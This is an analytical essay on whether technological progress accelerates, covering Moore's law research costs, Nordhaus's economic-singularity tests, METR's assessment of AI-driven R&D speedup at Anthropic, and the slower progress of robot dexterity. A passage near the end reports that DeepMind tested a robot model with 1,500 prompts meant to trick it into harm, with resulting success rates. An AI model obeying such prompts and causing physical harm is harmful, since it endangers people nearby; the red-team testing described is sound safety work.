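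Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because the human genome contains the instructions for building it. The compressed genome is about 50 million bytes, and he assigned half of that to the brain. He attributed the rest of the brain's apparent complexity to learning and to patterns repeated many times.

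A few rules can produce very complicated results, so a short genome does not mean that scientists can quickly work out how the brain functions. But developers have since made programs that write software and prove theorems, and they did not need to understand the brain first. They trained large networks, and the training determined the details, so Allen and Greaves were wrong about where progress would slow. Economists have separately measured whether each improvement takes more research than the one before.

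### The researchers behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares the growth of transistor counts with the research that went into it. It calculates an effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen by nearly 7 percent a year, or by half every ten years.

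"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that sustaining growth took more and more research effort in almost every area it examined, including crop yields and medicine. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity grew no faster.

This contradicts the assumption that produces acceleration in Kurzweil's model, which is that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the resources devoted to it. If that were true, eighteen times as many researchers would have cut the doubling time of transistor counts from two years to about six weeks, yet it stayed at two years. Kurzweil correctly expected people to devote more and more resources to computing, but they needed the additional resources just to maintain the old pace.

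Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 14 percent more researchers than the last. Some of the research had other aims, such as making chips use less power, so the 18-fold increase may overstate how much harder it became to add transistors.

### When feedback outweighs diminishing returns

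A simple growth equation can include both effects:

g = k × H × A^(s − d)

A is the level of a technology, g is its growth rate, H is the number of human researchers and k is a constant. The exponent s measures how much research benefits from better technology, so doubling A makes each researcher 2^s times as productive. The exponent d measures how much harder the remaining problems get, so the same doubling also divides each researcher's contribution by 2^d.

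With a fixed number of researchers, everything depends on which exponent is larger. If s is greater than d, growth speeds up. If they are equal, growth is steadily exponential, which is Kurzweil's basic model. If d is greater, growth slows down unless companies keep hiring. The doubling time after t years is

T = T₀ − (s − d) × ln 2 × t

where T₀ is the doubling time at the start. The table shows what happens to a technology that at first doubles every two years.

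| s − d | Growth over ten years | Doubling time after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 14-fold | 3.4 years |
| 0 | 32-fold | 2 years |
| +0.2 | 370-fold | 7 months |

In the last row, the equation gives infinite growth after about 14 years. In practice a shortage of electricity, raw materials or something else that the equation omits would slow growth before then.

We can estimate s − d for Moore's law from the findings of Bloom and colleagues. Transistor counts grew at a steady logarithmic rate of about 0.35 a year, while the number of researchers grew at about 0.067. For g to stay constant, (s − d) × 0.35 + 0.067 must equal zero, so s − d was about −0.2. This estimate already includes the help that chip designers got from better computers, because they used design software for most of the period. It is negative because that feedback was weaker than the growing difficulty of the work.

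A slightly larger s would have changed the sign. Computers helped chip designers with calculation and layout, but people still had to come up with ideas and plan experiments, which limited s. If software can do those things as well, extra computing power would act like extra researchers, and s could rise by far more than 0.2. The history of Moore's law is therefore a poor guide to what happens once AI systems can do much of the research.

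### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Very rapid progress in computing does not necessarily speed up growth in the whole economy. If computing makes up 5 percent of the cost of a product and cannot replace anything in the other 95 percent, then free computing makes the product at most 5 percent cheaper. Nordhaus, whose price series for computing goes back to 1850, examined whether computing could speed up growth across the economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined a singularity as a point after which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply and keep accelerating.

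In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers can replace labor and other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computers by buying so many more that computing takes up a growing share of their costs, and growth in computing increasingly drives growth in everything else. If it is below 1, computing's share of costs shrinks as computers get cheaper, and the inputs that improve slowly limit economic growth.

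If the hypothesis is right, ordinary statistics should show productivity growth rising, the share of income that goes to owners of capital climbing toward 100 percent, and computers and software making up more and more of all capital. Nordhaus found that the hypothesis failed most of his tests. Productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital had risen, but so slowly that at those rates a singularity was still many decades away.

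His data come from before companies began to use language models widely, so they provide little evidence about the effects of 2026's AI systems. But they are evidence against Kurzweil's view that the acceleration was already under way across the economy. Computing had by then become trillions of times cheaper, yet this had not made overall productivity grow ever faster.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

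AI research is a stronger case for feedback because its product is also one of its tools. AI companies hold most of the data on how much AI speeds up this research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before they had AI help. Anthropic cautions in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity instead of quality. In a note METR published in July, Thomas Kwa argued that standard economic assumptions still imply that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

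METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff examined internal data to see whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and whether AI was the reason. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution.

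The newsletter thezvi reproduces METR's list of the information it could see. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, the compute used in each kind of training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR found that Anthropic's models gained points on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) estimates from METR's chart that the trend rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. A linear rise in these scores corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so a doubled slope means that the doubling time of time horizons has halved. Kurzweil's law predicts this kind of acceleration,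 though he expected the rate of progress to take a decade to double.

Most of METR's team settled on an estimate of roughly twice the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Few had expected a large acceleration, according to thezvi.

The estimate depends on how METR analyzed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The estimate also depends on including unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's is higher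 because it includes newer models.

METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute could have contributed to progress in both periods, but its growth had not sped up in a way that would explain the change. This rules out the simplest alternative to feedback, that Anthropic just bought more chips.

METR then credited AI with most of the acceleration and guessed that AI's share was about 80 percent as of October 2026. If the pace of progress has doubled, that share means AI adds 80 percent of the earlier pace and other causes add 20 percent. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. A new method, such as the training behind reasoning models, can speed up progress without any feedback.

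Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up each person does not speed up the company by the same amount. People were still directing the research, and METR heard that AI sped it up mainly by assisting them and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

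Readers cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and most of the reasons for crediting AI. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made the cuts and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, he defends them by arguing that explaining the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. dprkay also quotes an Anthropic researcher who preferred an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic replaced in the public version with "[redacted non-AI factor]".

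dprkay redrew the published chart and found that it also fits a single jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes named hiring as a main cause. Either explanation would leave some acceleration, but less of it would be due to AI.

The measurement covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. METR also listed reasons its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

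### Whether the acceleration will compound

METR's estimate is good evidence that developers in at least one company used one generation of AI to build the next one faster, which is the first part of Kurzweil's mechanism. It does not cover chips or robots, where Kurzweil also expected progress to speed up, and the period is too short to show whether s is now greater than d.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that doubling progress requires a much larger gain in what researchers can do. She now works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

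1. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. Suppose that methods supplied between half and two thirds of the earlier growth and that compute keeps growing as before. To double the total, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. To find better methods, researchers need computers for experiments as well as their own labor. If the two matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labor times experiment compute. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computers therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
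3. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher rate, Cotra thinks that researchers may need to be about 10 times as productive to keep it up.

That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but neither number is reliable. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the weight given to experiment compute. If labor counted for two thirds of the result instead of half, the second step would give about 3 to 5 times as much labor instead of 4 to 9.

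Cotra warns that better AI will keep increasing researchers' productivity, and that simply extrapolating the resulting acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or compute would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its final view.

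Her third step also implies that if AI's boost to researchers' productivity stayed at today's level, progress would gradually fall back toward its earlier rate, because the problems get harder each year. Anthropic can keep its doubled pace only if each new model helps its researchers more than the last one did, and it can speed up further only if that help grows faster than the problems get harder.

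## How progress in robots differs from progress in software

The fifth step of the argument extends the gains in computing to robots. METR's evidence of faster progress is about software, which developers can copy for free and test in seconds. A robot also has to see where things are, move its own weight and grip objects, and faster chips help with some of these tasks much more than others.

### Moravec's paradox

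In the 1980s Moravec noticed that programmers could make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but could not give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec attributes the difference to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals survived by finding food, escaping predators and looking after their young, so the brain became extremely good at recognizing things and moving around. Skill at arithmetic made no difference to survival. People therefore do sums by picturing digits as shapes and writing them down, which occupies an enormous number of neurons for minutes. Moravec thought a few hundred neurons, wired for the purpose, could do the same work in milliseconds.

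How hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. By Moravec's estimate, a computer would need to run a billion instructions a second to match the retina alone, yet people see without noticing any effort. They need about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers.

If this were the whole explanation, robots would catch up as computers got faster, and in navigation they largely have. Moravec expected 1,000 MIPS, which he compared to the brain of a guppy, to be enough to guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar buildings. A desktop processor now has about 240 times that. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found robots delivering food in several cities and carrying goods around warehouses as ordinary commercial services. But it found that most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects were still in the laboratory. Since a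 $2,000 graphics card performs as many operations a second as Moravec thought the human brain did, robots must lack something besides computing power for these tasks.

The paradox also shows up in today's language models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, ahead of models built for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found from the separate scores that Astra excelled at tasks that needed knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The specialized models had the opposite strengths, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking.

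Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, got a similar result in November 2026. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes the test, in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate program kept it balanced, and they had five practice runs at each of ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models steered perfectly around packages in a warehouse, and Astra got full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had lifted it by pressing it between its palms, without closing its fingers.

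### How fast the parts of a robot improve

Processors are the only part of a robot with a long record of anything like Moore's law.

| Part | Record | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, calculations per dollar | AI chips, 2023–2025 | doubles every 1.7 years |
| Processor, calculations per joule | leading AI chips | doubles every 2 years |
| Battery, price | over $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, about $115 in 2024 | halves about every 4 years |
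| Battery, energy per kilogram | about 80 watt-hours in 1991, 250 to 300 in good cells today | doubles about every 20 years |

Cheaper batteries lower the cost of a robot, but only batteries that store more energy per kilogram let it work longer without carrying more weight. Someone who looked only at falling battery prices could easily overestimate how long a walking robot can work.

Good electric motors already turn about 90 percent of the electricity they use into motion, so a perfect motor would use only about a tenth less electricity. Designers can still make motors and gears lighter or cheaper, but Brooks doubts they can do so for long. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines that lift what people lift are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter of what it is now. At the recent rate for AI chips, the price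 of computing falls that much in less than three and a half years. Brooks's estimate counts only the saving from smaller machines, but mass production could lower prices further, as Wright's law predicts for many products.

Robot hands have changed very little. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks compares the two-fingered grippers he used at Stanford in the 1970s with those his company sold in the 2010s. The only difference is a small camera in the newer gripper, which would have been useless in the 1970s because computers that could process its images were too expensive. Camera chips and processors had improved enormously, while the fingers had stayed the same. The German manufacturer Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of such grippers. Engineers have also built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks wrote in September 2025 that none was strong and durable enough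 for industrial work.

Touch sensors have no agreed unit for measuring progress. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. They come in four types, which respond differently to steady pressure, changes in pressure and the area touched. A count of sensors per robot finger would not capture these differences.

### A worked example of cycle time

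A robot's cycle time is how long it takes to do its job once. Suppose a robot takes 40 seconds to put a part in a tray, spending 16 seconds computing what to do and 24 seconds moving its arm and gripping the part. Suppose also that its processor doubles in speed every two years and nothing else changes.

| Years from now | Computing | Moving and gripping | Cycle time | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
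| 0 | 16 seconds | 24 seconds | 40 seconds | 90 |
| 4 | 4 seconds | 24 seconds | 28 seconds | 129 |
| 10 | 0.5 seconds | 24 seconds | 24.5 seconds | 147 |
| 20 | 0.02 seconds | 24 seconds | 24 seconds | 150 |

After 20 years the processor is 1,000 times as fast, and the robot does 1.67 times as much work. Most of that gain comes in the first four years. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

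overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the time that the improving part takes at the start, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. With f at 0.4, the speedup can never exceed 1/0.6, however large s gets. At that point, an arm that moved and gripped twice as fast would cut the cycle from 24 seconds to 12, which is more than any further improvement in the processor could save.

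The rule also favors computing where computing takes up most of the time. Robocurve, which runs robotics experiments, had GPT-6 Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. According to Laurente-Ticong, the median time was 16.6 minutes at first. Robocurve then changed the control software, but not the arms or the model, so that Astra could adjust the arms' speed and send several commands in a single reply. The median time fell to 4 minutes, and successes rose from five out of ten to all ten.

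Robots controlled by general language models still spend much of their time waiting. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra has to pause for seconds before each movement and is too large to run on a computer inside the robot. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen at Princeton doubts this, because Astra reacts too slowly when something in its surroundings changes. Faster chips would help with the pauses, so Moore's law is a sound reason to expect progress on this problem.

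### The shortage of training data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. Nobody had been recording the forces in their fingers.

A rough calculation illustrates the gap in training data between language models and robot models. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, its 2022 language model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 67 million hours to read. To train Gemini Robotics 2.5, its robot model of November 2026, Google DeepMind used touch data covering 5,000 hours of handling objects, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). The reading time is about 13,000 times as long. The comparison is crude, because the robot model also learned from other data, and because an hour of camera pictures and joint positions contains far more numbers than an hour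 of reading, though many of them repeat.

Robot companies have four main ways to get more.

In remote operation, a person controls the robot while a computer records what it does. According to the robotics engineer Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, an operator usually repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. This works for folding towels, but the operator usually cannot feel what the robot touches or control its fingers separately, and Holson estimates from videos that the precision is only 1 to 3 centimetres. These limits remain even with a human brain in charge, whereas Moravec believed that arms and other mechanisms good enough for manual work already existed and that robots lacked only the brain. If a skilled person cannot do delicate work through a robot, better software will not be enough either until somebody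 improves the hands, the sensors or the controls.

Video of people is much more plentiful. Tesla trains its robots on video from workers who wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up, and the company Figure also uses first-person video. The recordings show where hands go but not how hard they press.

Simulation uses computing power to produce data. A real robot can record at most 24 hours a day, but a simulator can run thousands of copies of it at once, according to the study notes *Simulation and Human Mocap*. This is the most direct way for cheaper chips to improve robots. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon model generated thousands of simulated trials from a scene recorded with real cameras. But simulators leave things out. *Understanding Robots* describes how Fetch Robotics assumed in its simulation that warehouse workers would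 always go to the nearest robot. They did not, and this small mistake greatly affected how well the company's software performed. Fauna Robotics had a robot that could walk on almost anything until it encountered one rough carpet, and its engineers then bought many carpets.

Robots already in service could supply the most realistic data. A thousand of them working around the clock would record 5,000 hours in five hours, and would match Chinchilla's 67 million hours of reading in under eight years. But someone would have to deploy a thousand robots before they work well. Carmakers can collect data from their customers because a car is useful before it can drive itself. A humanoid that cannot yet do housework earns no money while it is learning. The Chinese cities of Beijing and Shenzhen have supported state-backed "data factories" that collect recordings from robots, as Jungco reports in *Spirit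 AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking*.

### Whether robots have scaling laws

Language-model developers can use scaling laws to predict how much ten times the data or compute will lower the loss. The evidence for robots supports only the weaker claim that broad training helps. The Toyota Research Institute trained a model on many tasks, adjusted it to each one, and compared it with models trained on a single task, using 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Rivière and Denain report that the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all the tasks.

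They think robotics is now reaching the point that language modelling passed in the 2010s, when adapting a general model became better than building a new one for each task. All the leading companies working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now start from a general model. But Toyota's result does not show how much another tenfold increase in data would help. Even the general models still need extra training for each difficult task. Physical Intelligence, an American company, collected less than nine hours of extra data for most tasks in a set that Holson had devised as a "robot Olympics", and its robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time.

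A skill learned on one robot may also fail on another. Software runs the same way on every computer of the same model, but robots differ in their joints, hands and weight. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls moving skills between robot bodies "incredibly difficult". According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, her DeepMind team's model can adapt to a new two-armed robot after a few hours of training. If that works widely, companies could pool data from many kinds of robot, which would ease the shortage of data.

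### Brooks on dexterity

Brooks, who warned against trusting exponential trends in general, also thinks that companies training humanoid robots on video are collecting the wrong data and that more of it will not help.

He starts by arguing that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text only after engineers had prepared the data in ways that suited human senses. Speech systems receive sound divided into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep what a listener needs. Image systems use a network design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models use text, which people invented to record speech. Nothing similar exists for touch. People have never had a way to store a touch and replay it somewhere else, so engineers do not know which parts of the signal to keep.

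To show that touch matters, Brooks describes an experiment from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish neuroscientist. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

This is good evidence that touch makes people quicker, but she did eventually light the match. She had also learned the skill when her fingers had normal feeling. One reader of the essay objected that a system trained without touch might learn to rely on other signals. Another pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that the law clerk's dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. A factory worker often has to reach somewhere out of sight and pick out the right object by feel, and video cannot help with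 that.

Language models are the most difficult precedent for Brooks's argument. He admits that experts, including himself, had expected machines to need experience of the world before they could use language well, and that these models learned to do so without it. He may be making the same mistake about touch. But the internet held an enormous amount of text, and no comparable record of skilled hand use exists.

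He concludes that robots will not learn human dexterity from video alone, and that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the problem was only "a few-years-away", according to Scientific American.

### Results from laboratories and factories

DeepMind published detailed success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Innovation Post reports the figures, which come from Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, and a pair of Franka robot arms.

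| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with five-fingered Sharpa hands | unscrewing a light bulb | 92 percent |
| | screwing one in | 36 percent |
| | closing a garbage bag | 44 percent |
| | closing a ziplock bag | 40 percent |
| | using a dustpan | 32 percent |
| Apollo with Inspire hands | picking objects from a shelf | 76 percent |
| | picking objects from the floor | 46 percent |
| Franka arms with two-fingered grippers | sorting tools into kits | 79 percent |
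| | precise insertion | 90 percent |

A person screwing in a bulb lines up the thread mostly by feel, while unscrewing it takes only a grip and a twist. The 56-point gap between the two tasks is what we would expect from Brooks's argument. The simple grippers also did well at precise work, but on different tasks from the hands, so the figures can't show whether grippers or hands are better.

In November DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, with success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than before, depending on the task. These gains are relative, so even the largest would raise a 36 percent success rate only to 72 percent. The more important result came from working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 robots there took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts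 and laid them in trays in the order each car needed. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time and corrected gaps in the trays on their own.

This puts Brooks's date in doubt but fits his view of touch. Only 14 months after his essay, humanoids with five-fingered hands were doing useful work in a car factory. DeepMind called the project a pilot, so nobody has yet shown that it pays. But the model had trained on touch data as well as video and simulation, much as Brooks recommended. Hardware makers are also turning to touch. Nvidia's 2026 design for a standard humanoid includes hands with touch sensors, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*.

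The Mercedes-Benz pilot is not the only example. Rivière and Denain report that by early 2026 the Chinese battery maker CATL had humanoids plugging connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which sag and twist and are notoriously hard for robots to handle. If CATL saves money this way, the wait that Brooks put at ten years lasted only months.

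Robots that do not look like people have progressed further than humanoid ones. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks thousands of kinds of goods from storage shelves at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99 percent of the time, possibly 99.9. Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to unload heavy boxes from containers faster than people do. Both work in places that their owners arranged to suit them. In homes, where every kitchen is different, only laundry folding and tidying were close to practical use.

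Robots are also slow, typically taking 3 to 10 times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At the fast end of the range, those 20 hours equal nearly seven hours of human work, which makes up for much of the difference, but at the slow end they equal only two.

The New World's *Meet AI's silver medallists* (2025) reports that humanoids raced over 1,500 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2025. Such races test balance, motors and batteries, but they don't bring robots much closer to being able to load a washing machine.

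### Reliability and safety

Customers expect far fewer failures from a robot than from a chatbot, because a robot that fails may stop a production line, break something or hurt someone, while a chatbot's user can ask again after a bad answer.

Moravec learned from the mobile robots of the 1980s and 1990s that customers sent back machines that had worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over somebody's foot or fell down the stairs. They forgave a robot that went six months before its first serious problem. A factory robot that handles one part a minute for eight hours a day would handle 60,000 parts in six months, assuming 125 working days.

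| Success rate per part | Failures in six months | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 96 percent | 2,400 | 19 a day |
| 99 percent | 600 | about 5 a day |
| 99.9 percent | 60 | one every two days |
| 99.998 percent | about 1 | once in six months |

To improve from 96 to 99.9 percent accuracy, a robot has to fail 40 times less often. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the last 4 percent at Mercedes-Benz would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada said that developers have to choose between a robot that does a few jobs with the highest accuracy and one that can do many. Some employers can tolerate frequent failures if each one is cheap. Vulcan, for example, calls a person when it cannot handle an item, and a dropped bag of sweets costs very little.

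Driving errors can do serious harm, which is why driverless cars took so long to go from a good demonstration to a commercial service. In 1995 an experimental van called Navlab V crossed the United States and drove itself more than 95 percent of the way, using a 25-MIPS laptop. Five percent of that trip of about 2,800 miles is 140 miles, far too much for a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened the first driverless taxi service to the general public near Phoenix in 2020. In those 25 years, the same span as Singer's forecast, computing power grew thousands of times over, and most of the work on driverless cars went into handling rare events.

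Proving that a car is safe enough also takes far longer than running a software test. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. If a driverless fleet killed people at exactly that rate, its chance of going n million miles without a death would be

p = e^(−n/80)

This falls to 5 percent when n is about 240, so a company would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death before it could say with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers. A thousand cars each covering 50,000 miles a year would take almost five years to do that. Less serious crashes are much more common, so they provide evidence sooner, but they can't fully establish how deadly the cars are. Whenever engineers change the software substantially, they also have to ask how much the earlier miles still count as evidence.

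The companies have nevertheless succeeded. Brooks, usually a sceptic, wrote in 2025 that people had come to expect human-level city driving from robotaxis with no crew on board. He added that in every service so far, people watched the cars remotely and occasionally stepped in. Both sides can therefore fairly cite driving as a precedent, since it shows that robots can eventually work safely among people and that the last few percent can take decades.

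Unlike cars, walking robots can fall on people. Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-sized one. He notes that doubling a robot's height multiplies its weight by eight, and concludes that the energy also rises eightfold. In a fall, the energy rises 16-fold, because the robot is eight times heavier and falls from twice the height. A large humanoid can therefore be dangerous even if a small one seems harmless in a video.

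A reader writing on behalf of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories already keep many industrial robots in separate work areas and could do the same with humanoids. Agility expected that within 24 months it would have a robot that could work safely beside people in industry, and called that timetable conservative. Brooks advised against counting on it.

Robots also have to refuse dangerous orders. UA.News reports that DeepMind wrote 1,500 prompts meant to trick a robot into doing harm, and that its new system stayed safe 98.8 percent of the time, up from 73.5 percent for an earlier model. At 98.8 percent, about 18 of the prompts would still succeed. Infobae puts the new system's rate at 99.5 percent.

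### Time horizons outside software

METR's time horizon allows a rough comparison between robots and software, because both physical and mental tasks can be measured by how long they take people. METR found exponential trends in other fields similar to the one in software, but with very different time horizons. It expects the horizons for all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

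AI performance differs greatly even between tasks done on a screen. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People succeed on it about 73 percent of the time and typically take under two minutes. The leading AI systems scored only a little over 40 percent when they could already do many roughly hour-long programming tasks. The activities that robots learn from remote operators usually last 10 to 30 seconds, while the time horizon for software tasks had reached many hours by 2026.

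If robots and software improve at the same rate, robots stay behind by a fixed delay of one doubling time for each factor of two between their horizons. At METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, the delay is 3.8 years if robots' horizon is 100 times shorter and 5.6 years if it is 1,000 times shorter. At the faster doubling time of 131 days, the delays are 2.4 and 3.6 years. Someone who accepts these figures could expect robots to do long and varied physical jobs by the early 2030s.

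The least certain part of that calculation is the assumption that robots will keep up the same doubling time. Software improved quickly because developers could buy more computers, run more experiments and check the answers automatically. Simulation gives robot developers some of the same advantages, but they also need trials on real machines, which wear out, and each trial takes as long as the task itself.

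## How earlier forecasts of this kind turned out

For decades, forecasters have predicted when robots and intelligent machines would arrive, and many of those dates have passed. Anyone who scores such a forecast has to decide how early or late an event can come and still count. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) allowed an error of up to 30 percent of the forecast's length. Under that rule, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 counts as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, and a 20-year forecast gets six years of leeway on either side.

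### Moravec's robots

Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, expected general-purpose robots to match a series of animals as their computers got faster.

| Animal | Computing power | Expected by | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 10,000 MIPS | 2020 | almost any simple chore, following fixed programs |
| Mouse | 300,000 MIPS | about 2033 | learn from success and failure |
| Monkey | 10 million MIPS | about 2043 | rehearse tasks in simulation |
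| Human | 300 million MIPS | about 2053 | reason abstractly and generalize |

He estimated the computing power needed to match a person by comparing the retina with robot vision programs. By that estimate, personal computers were then about 100,000 times too weak, and he expected the price trend to close the gap in 20 to 30 years. He also compared the progress of robots with evolution. In about 20 years, robots had advanced as far as animals did in 200 million years, from the first nervous systems to a brain like a guppy's. At that pace, robots would cover the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry in about 35 years.

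These dates already revised an earlier forecast. In 1999 Moravec expected the lizard-like robot by 2010 and the human-like one by 2040. Four years later he had postponed the lizard-like robot by ten years and doubled his estimate of the computing power it would need.

The computing power arrived in time. A desktop processor now runs at about 240,000 MIPS, which is 24 times what the lizard needed and most of what the mouse needed. The robot Moravec had in mind was the size of a person and could pick up clutter, take inventory, open doors and mow the lawn, but nobody was selling one in 2020, or in 2025, when the five years of leeway ran out. In early 2026, Rivière and Denain found that only laundry folding and tidying were close to practical use in homes.

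The abilities also came in a different order than Moravec expected. Developers now routinely train robots by trial and error and in simulation, and some robots run on language models that reason well, but robots still cannot reliably do the simple chores he expected them to do first.

In 1999 he said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some skills once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. A $2,000 graphics card now performs as many operations a second as he thought the brain did, yet the best language models cannot get a robot to load a dishwasher. This is evidence against his view, but it is not conclusive, because the card has only about 1/3,000 of the memory he thought necessary.

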